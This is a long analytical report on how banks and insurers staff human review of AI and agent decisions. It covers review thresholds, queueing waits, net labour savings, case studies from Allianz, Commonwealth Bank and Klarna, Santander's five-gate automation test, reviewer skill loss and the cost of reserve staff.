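Asking employees for approval less often stops nearly four times as many harmful actions, although ten of the 40 never reach a person. If those ten are all small refunds, they cost the bank at most £500 in total. The result depends on the assumed catch rates. Employees asked to approve every action would have to catch 38% of the harmful ones to do as well, and the bank can test whether they do by planting errors.

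When an agent sends more requests for approval, the bank has reason to examine the agent before hiring more reviewers. If half the requests come from one badly worded template, the bank should fix the template. It shouldn't raise a limit just because the queue is long, but it could raise the limit to £60 if employees have approved 600 refunds between £50 and £60 and a careful check finds no mistakes among them.

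### What banks and payment firms are running

Most of the documented live uses do not move money. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at the American bank BNY are building agents on an internal platform, which supports more than 125 live uses of AI. These figures come from a case study by OpenAI, which supplies the bank, and some of the uses may not involve agents. The payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes each week, all after human review. These changes alter Stripe's software and affect payments only indirectly.

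DBS uses AI for more than drafting credit papers. Its legal and compliance teams use AI models and agents to detect fraud in real time and draft reports of suspicious transactions, according to The Business Times' *新加坡金融管理局 (金管局) 携手金融业者为人工智能代理制定安全保障措施*. Agents that support more complex workflows were still in trials in May 2026.

There is some evidence that agents complete whole financial decisions. In November 2025 the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, described an emerging use of agents to process credit applications from underwriting to approval and to handle standard insurance claims from end to end (Lee, 2025, *Monetary Authority of Singapore MD On Fostering Responsible AI Adoption*). Lee's report names no firms and gives no volumes.

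The SAFR paper includes examples from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), MAS reports that industry members have applied the framework to payments and treasury work, document review in wealth management, and drafting client material. Applying a framework may mean anything from a design exercise to a live service, so these examples are weak evidence that agents are already moving customers' money. They are consistent with the British survey, in which few firms expected to let agents initiate payments.

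Firms that let staff build their own agents cannot rate thousands of changing agents by hand. Hsu and colleagues propose setting a ceiling for the whole platform, such as "no agent built here can exceed T2 or move funds", and enforcing it in software so that it applies to every agent. However, one fault in the platform then undermines the limits on all agents at once.

Several Singaporean projects are plans or experiments. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS has released open-source software based on SAFR for firms to experiment with. On 19 November 2026, Chia announced a sandbox, or controlled trial, for agents that manage companies' cash and make payments. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* gives the example of an agent that monitors a company's cash and the payments it owes, and decides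 when and where money should move. The company would set the agent's mandate, and the bank would set the controls and the terms for accepting each instruction.

Chia also announced a "Know Your Agent" protocol for agents that belong to customers. A bank would use it to find out whom an agent represents, what authority it has and how reliable it is. Some customers already give agents the passwords to their financial accounts, which Chia advised against. The bank then can't tell whether the customer or the agent is giving an instruction, or whether the agent is exceeding its orders.

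Chia also raised the question of who should pay when a customer's agent makes a mistake, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, which covered the same speech. The question is unsettled and could soon reach the invented bank's disputes team. If a customer's own agent bought the wrong £300 camera, she may truthfully report that she never made the payment, and the bank's agent would find an unfamiliar shop and device, just as it would after a theft. Until the rules are clearer, the bank should add "a customer's agent may have made this payment" to the reasons for calling a person.

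## Labour savings, staffing and reserve capacity

Staff at the hypothetical bank spend time on every case that is referred to a person, and on the samples, appeals and planted errors used to check the system. The bank has to subtract all of that time from the hours of work automation removes to calculate what automation saves.

### From files to people

Suppose a bank sends 15% of its 10,000 monthly loan applications to officers for review. At 20 minutes each, the 1,500 applications take 500 hours. The bank pays each officer for about 140 hours a month, but training and meetings leave 120 for reviews, so it needs about 4.2 officers (500 ÷ 120).

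An officer needs 12 of the 20 minutes to read a file. Half-hour calls to the 200 applicants with the thinnest records add an average of four minutes a file, and written reasons, second readings, test files and handovers add about four more. If the bank plans on only 12 minutes a file, its officers will probably stop making the calls.

| Share sent to review | Files a month | Hours | Reviewers needed |
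|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,500 | 500 | 4.2 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 833 | 6.9 |
| 45% (the widest review band and every refusal above it) | 4,500 | 1,500 | 12.5 |

If the share of cases sent to human review rises from 15% to 25%, the reviewers' workload increases by two-thirds. This can happen without a rule change, for example when a recession pushes more applicants into the middle of the score range.

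At £100 an hour, the longer, 20-minute review costs £33 instead of £20. If review removes half the expected error cost, this also raises the lower cut-off from 1% to 1.7% and lowers the upper one from 90% to 83%.

### Counting the saving

net saving = staff time removed − review − appeals − monitoring − cost of the system − extra errors − fallback

Before automation, officers at the invented bank read all 10,000 files at 12 minutes each. The table shows an illustrative month afterwards.

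| Item | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time removed | 2,000 hours | +£200,000 |
| Review | 500 hours on 1,500 files | −£50,000 |
| Appeals | 75 hours on 150 cases | −£7,500 |
| Monitoring | 100 hours on a sample of 500 automatic approvals | −£10,000 |
| The system | Licence, data and engineers | −£25,000 |
| Extra errors | Five more bad approvals than officers would have made | −£20,000 |
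| Fallback | 340 hours, which bring the team from 4.2 reviewers to seven | −£34,000 |
| **Net saving** | | **£53,500** |

The bank's net saving is about 27% of the original cost, much less than the 75% cut in time spent on loan decisions suggests. That time falls from 2,000 hours to 500, but 1,015 of the 2,000 hours come back in other forms.

The row for errors is the least certain, and could turn out to be a saving rather than a cost. In the randomised car-loan experiment, the algorithm's loans defaulted less often than those underwritten by people. If the invented bank's system made five fewer bad approvals than its officers, the bank would save £93,500.

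Saving an hour of work also doesn't necessarily save the bank £100. That hourly figure includes rent and software, which the bank may go on paying for after an officer leaves. If eight managers each save an eighth of their week, the bank gains a full week of work but still pays eight salaries. The saved time reduces spending only when the bank employs fewer people, pays less overtime or avoids hiring.

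If the bank reviewed 4,500 files and kept the same reserve, it would spend another £100,000 and lose £46,500 a month, before counting the bad loans that the extra reviews prevent. The extra reviews may still be worthwhile, but the bank would have to justify them as protection against losses rather than as a labour saving.

### Why queues lengthen near full use

The 4.2 reviewers have just enough hours for the work, but in practice that is too few because files arrive unevenly and some take far longer than others. A reviewer with nothing to read for an hour on Tuesday can't save that hour for Thursday's files. If reviewers are busy nearly all the time, they have too few free hours to clear the backlog from one busy spell before the next starts.

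A formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges gives the average wait when work arrives at random and takes varying amounts of time. Five reviewers can read at most 1,800 files a month, and the formula gives these waits:

| Files a month | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average wait before an officer opens a file |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 83% | 15 minutes |
| 1,620 | 90% | 30 minutes |
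| 1,710 | 95% | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 1,782 | 99% | 6 hours 30 minutes |

The waits are in working hours. Between the first row and the last, the number of files rises by 19% and the wait becomes 26 times as long. Real waits are often longer, because applications bunch together on Monday mornings or after an advertisement. Above 1,800 files a month, the queue keeps growing. At 2,500, it grows by 700 files every month.

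Seven reviewers could barely handle the 2,500 files. They would be busy 99% of the time, and files would wait nearly six hours on average. In a normal month, the same seven would be busy 60% of the time, and files would wait about a minute. A manager who sees only the 60% figure will want to cut the team to five, and the cut will seem right as long as demand stays normal.

### Clearing a queue by moving the cut-offs

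With five reviewers and 700 unread files, the bank could clear the backlog most quickly by letting the system decide more cases, but this would cost more than having officers review them. Suppose the bank raises its lower cut-off so that the system approves those 700 applications, whose average risk of default is 6%. About 42 borrowers would default, at a cost of £168,000. Officers would have prevented half of that loss, or £84,000, for about £23,000 of their time. The looser cut-off would therefore lose the bank about £61,000 a month, more than the whole net saving in the table above.

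The manager sees the queue disappear at once, but the defaults emerge over the following year. The loss could also be much larger than the scores predict, because the change that caused the surge may have made the scores inaccurate. If the 700 borrowers' actual risk of default were 12%, 84 would default.

The bank could instead refuse more applicants automatically, which would cost only £400 per wrong refusal. However, its register requires an officer to read every refusal.

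A third response is to spend less time on each file. If five reviewers divide their 600 hours among 2,500 files, each file gets 14.4 minutes. This change doesn't show in the settings, because the board's cut-offs stay the same, but reviewers stop calling applicants and the catch rate probably falls.

It is better to agree on the response before the surge. The bank can offer overtime, borrow trained staff from other departments, tell applicants to expect a longer wait, and start with the files where a review is worth most. If the owner of the decision loosens a cut-off, the change should have an end date, and checkers should draw a separate sample from the loans it let through.

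### What companies report

Most public evidence on labour savings comes from the companies that made them, and few of the figures measure staff time.

The insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven AI agents check the policy, compare the claim with weather records, look for fraud and calculate the payment, among other tasks. An employee then reads a summary and decides on the payment. The company says that a claim reaches the employee within five minutes and that the system cuts processing and settlement time by 80%.

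These are company claims, and they aren't quite consistent. The same article puts the old processing time at four days or more, while Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* puts it at around seven days and says it is now less than one. In April 2026, Allianz Australia (2026) still described the system as piloted there, with "the potential" to reduce the average time.

All of these figures measure how long the customer waits. A task that needs five minutes of work but takes four days to complete must have spent nearly all of that time in a queue, and Allianz confirms that after a storm its staff were busy with more complex claims. The system's main benefit may therefore be surge capacity, which is valuable, but neither article reports how many staff hours it saves or how many payments are wrong. An employee must also approve each payment, which still limits how quickly claims can be paid.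 If a storm brings 5,000 claims and each approval takes three minutes, the approvals will take 250 staff hours.

Allianz says it processed 49.7% of its German pet-insurance claims in 2025 with no human involvement, and sent uncertain cases to staff. Having a person make the final decision on small claims is therefore a choice the company made for one product in another country, and it takes staff time.

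#### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its customer enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reports that the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

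The union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, after the bank refused to be open about call volumes. In August the bank reversed the 45 job cuts. It apologised to the employees and told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

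The bank's statement doesn't settle whether calls rose or fell, but even its own figure of 2,000 calls a week gives weak support for 45 redundancies. If a call takes ten minutes, including the notes afterwards, 2,000 calls take 333 hours, the work of about 11 people who each spend 30 hours a week on calls. The bank may have had other reasons for the larger number, but it would have had to show them.

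The bank kept using AI in customer service after the reversal. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* reports that by May 2026 the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee, though that figure depends on whether the bank counts abandoned conversations as resolved. Citing Bloomberg, the article also reports that hundreds of people who had answered the bank's online chats for an outside contractor lost their jobs in July. The bank's own headcount excludes contractors' jobs, so it would miss both this saving and the job losses.

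Not all of Commonwealth Bank's recent job cuts are the result of AI. The Business Times' *Australia’s biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push* reports that the bank announced about 120 cuts in April 2026, and that the union's statement described six of them as "impacted by automation". The union later put the year's total above 1,000. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* reports that, according to the bank, more than 500 of the people affected moved to other roles.

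National Australia Bank plans to eliminate up to 2,500 Australian roles by mid-2027 and redirect savings towards technology and efficiency, according to International Business Times' *National Australia Bank Announces 2,500 Job Cuts in Workforce Simplification Push* (2026). Planning to cut jobs to fund technology is not evidence that technology already in use has saved labour.

#### Klarna and the firms that rehired

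Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, claims one of the largest savings. In late 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said its AI customer-service agent had saved $60 million and was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, up from 700 at the start of the year (CX Dive, 2025).

Klarna had already changed course by then. It had stopped hiring customer-service staff and relied on the chatbot, but service quality declined and customers became dissatisfied, as Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges* recounts. In 2025 it began recruiting people again, and Siemiatkowski acknowledged that the company had gone too far in relying on the chatbot to cut costs, according to Boston 25 News' *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*. The return to hiring is compatible with the claim that the chatbot did the work of 853 agents, because a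 chatbot can handle a huge number of routine questions well and a smaller number of hard ones badly. Klarna counted the table's first row properly but underestimated the cost of errors.

Surveys suggest that such reversals are fairly common, though the best-known survey comes from Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when companies hire. Of the 2,000 American hiring managers it asked, 32% said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it, according to International Business Times' *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. Of those who had rehired, 40% cited knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace, and 38% cited a greater need for human oversight than they had expected. The share reporting that they had cut and rehired was highest in finance, at 44%, according to International Business Times' *AI Layoffs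 Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*.

TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* reports that only 20% of the 321 customer-service leaders surveyed by the research firm Gartner in October 2025 had reduced headcount while moving to AI. This result and the previous survey's can both be true, because most firms may cut nobody while many of those that do cut jobs cut too many.

### Santander's test for whole jobs

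To avoid a mistake like Commonwealth Bank's, a bank needs to examine a job before removing it. The AI research lab at the Spanish bank Santander published a method for this in July 2026. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) argues that the usual calculation of cost and speed leaves out four long-term risks. The method scores each risk from 0 to 1 and puts the job through five gates in order, stopping at the first one it fails.

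| Gate | What it measures | To pass | If the job fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Net benefit | Saving from automation, by default in direct costs | At least 15% | Keep the human role |
| 2. Tacit knowledge erosion | Loss of judgement that nobody can fully write down | Below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| 3. Resilience reduction | Loss of manual backup and of people who notice new threats | Below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
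| 4. Regulatory exposure | Chance and cost of having to bring human oversight back | Below 0.70 | Hybrid: AI executes, a person supervises |
| 5. Social capital | Loss of trust among customers and staff | Below 0.70 | Augment: AI assists, a person decides |
| Composite check | Weighted average of the four risk scores | Below 0.60 | Hybrid |

The composite weights tacit knowledge and regulatory exposure at 0.30 each, resilience at 0.25 and social capital at 0.15. Its threshold is lower than the gates' so that it can catch a job that scores 0.65 on all four factors. The gates are applied first, so averaging can't hide a dangerous score.

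#### The British loan-approval role

The paper includes a worked example of the regulatory score for a loan-approval role in Britain. The score has three parts, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

1. **Consequences for customers.** The role affects customers directly (0.8), involves credit (1.0) and uses sensitive data (0.6). Weighted, that makes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. This is the highest possible result, so it rescales to 1.
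2. **Jurisdiction.** Three bodies audit the role (1.0), regulation requires a human in the loop (1.0), and there have been sanctions before (0.8). The weighted sum is 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. Multiplying by 1.1, the factor for the United Kingdom, gives 1.034, which rescales to 0.913.
3. **Reversal.** Bringing human oversight back would cost €200,000. The scale ends at €500,000, so the result is 0.4.

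regulatory exposure = 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.913 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.845

The paper rounds this to 0.85. It is above 0.70, so the role fails the fourth gate and becomes a hybrid.

The result depends on whether the assessor says that regulation "requires" a human in the loop. That is doubtful, because British law lets a system decide an ordinary personal loan if the customer can have a person intervene afterwards. If the assessor answers no, the jurisdiction part falls to 0.506 and the total to 0.68, and the role passes the gate. The composite check might still stop it. With the paper's example scores of 0.56 for tacit knowledge in a senior role and 0.61 for resilience in loan approval, the composite reaches 0.60 if the score for social capital is about 0.5 or higher.

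The prescribed remedy is also odd because it is stricter for jobs that fail on customers' trust than for jobs that fail because the law requires a human in the loop. In the first case, a person decides. In the second, the AI executes and a person supervises, which may not satisfy the law.

#### Automation debt

A firm can automate one small task after another, each of them safe by itself, until nobody can run the process by hand. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call this accumulation **automation debt** and measure it as a ratio:

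automation density = minutes of work in automated tasks ÷ minutes of work in all tasks

A warning appears if the ratio is 0.80 or more and regulation requires none of the remaining human steps. In the paper's example, a loan process has five tasks of equal length: digitising documents, verifying identity, fetching the credit record, scoring the application and producing the offer. If the firm automates all five, the ratio is 1.00 and the warning appears. If regulation requires a person to do the scoring and the firm automates the rest, the ratio is 0.80 but no warning appears.

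The exception is questionable because it cancels the warning for a legally required reviewer who approves everything without reading it, but not for a careful reviewer whom the bank employs by choice. The hypothetical bank should calculate the ratio without the exception and then check whether the remaining people could run the process.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that their method is preliminary. The weights and thresholds come from discussions among the lab's own experts and are not official Santander policy. The worked examples are stylised jobs. A comparison with past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet, and nobody has measured whether two assessors would fill in the 40-field form alike. They also warn that a firm could adjust the settings to justify cuts it had already chosen. For now the method is most useful as a list of questions, and a bank shouldn't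 treat the difference between scores of 0.68 and 0.72 as meaningful.

### Who becomes the expert reviewer

The second gate points to a training problem that appears only after some years. Before automation, each of the invented bank's 14 officers read about 700 files a month, most of them ordinary. Afterwards, each of five reviewers reads 300, all of them doubtful. If a new officer must read 5,000 files to become a good judge of loans, this used to take about seven months and now takes about 17. New officers also rarely see the ordinary applications that would help them recognise an unusual one.

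Sisodia calls this the AI apprenticeship paradox, because the people who gain most from AI's help are often the ones who used to learn by doing the work that AI now does. He cites a large field study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised novices' productivity much more than that of experienced staff, perhaps because it passed on the best workers' methods. He also cites a school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which unrestricted access to a GPT model improved students' practice work but could make them perform worse once they had to work without it. A version with learning safeguards avoided much of the harm.

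This is weak evidence about loan officers. Sisodia collects other people's results, doesn't claim to cover all the research, and adds no data of his own. He warns against applying the school result mechanically to business education, and banks differ from schools even more. Santander's protocol assumes that the risk to tacit knowledge grows by 0.03 a year as AI takes over routine cases, but that figure is expert opinion too. Loss of skill among reviewers is therefore a plausible risk, but it has hardly been measured in finance.

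Employers disagree about what to do. IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, and its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, says that without new recruits there will be "no pipeline" in three to five years. Matt Comyn, the chief executive of Commonwealth Bank, expects some careers to "steepen" as people use AI to take on complex work sooner, according to The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*. He may be right about people who can already judge a loan, but it is less clear how someone who has never read an ordinary loan file would learn to judge one.

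The invented bank can give trainees practice with little extra work, because it already checks 500 automatic approvals a month. A trainee could read half of them without seeing the system's answer, and an experienced officer could reread 50 of hers in ten hours. Nearly all of these loans are sound, so the bank should mix in closed files that ended in refusal or default. Sisodia proposes a similar sequence for students, who would work first unaided and then with AI, search for planted errors, give an oral defence and later take a test on a new case. He says nobody has yet shown that this design works better.

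If one reviewer leaves each year and training takes 18 months, the bank must always have one or two people in training. To check whether experienced staff are losing skill, it could have each of its seven reviewers decide 50 closed files twice a year with no recommendation on the screen. The exercise takes 70 hours and costs £7,000, and a falling score would be better evidence of skill loss than any of the studies above.

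### Paying for spare staff

**Reserve capacity** means the trained staff and manual procedures that a firm keeps beyond its normal needs to handle surges and system failures. Supporters compare it to insurance, which seems wasteful until it is needed.

Suppose the bank has to switch off its lending system for a week in which 2,300 people apply for loans. Seven reviewers working on nothing else could handle about 970 applications at 12 minutes each. Ten trained colleagues from branches and debt collection could read the other 1,330. Without those colleagues, the bank would lose about 466 loans and £186,000 in interest if half of the 1,330 applicants went to another lender and 70% of those who left would have got a loan.

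To stay competent, the ten colleagues each need a day of practice a month, which costs £7,000 a month for the group, or £84,000 a year. On these figures, the arrangement pays for itself if such a week happens at least about once every two years. Keeping ten full-time reviewers only for emergencies would cost £120,000 a month, which no likely outage would justify.

Critics of reserve staff point out that customers pay for them. The 340 spare hours and the practice days together cost £41,000 a month, or about £6 on each of the bank's 7,000 loans. That is small compared with the £400 of interest on a typical loan, but it recurs every month, and a competitor without a reserve can charge less. Customers also wait longer if the bank holds back easy applications for officers to practise on, because an applicant who could have had an answer in a minute has to wait until the afternoon. Officers can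 avoid causing this delay by practising on files that the system has already decided.

Managers also find it hard to keep reserve staff free, because other departments borrow people who seem idle. After two years without an outage, the reserve staff are still on the organisation chart but no longer available. Some firms would do better to spend the money on a second, simpler system, such as a short scorecard that approves only the safest applicants when the main model is off. A scorecard costs almost nothing to keep ready, but it can't assess doubtful applications, and it helps only if it doesn't depend on the data supplier or computer network that has just failed.

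A bank that compares only its own costs will tend to keep too few reserve staff, because the shortage also harms customers. During a surge, a tired officer may refuse an applicant after six minutes, or an applicant may miss a deadline for a flat because nobody can process the loan that week. These customers have no say in how many staff the bank keeps and don't know that they are at risk.
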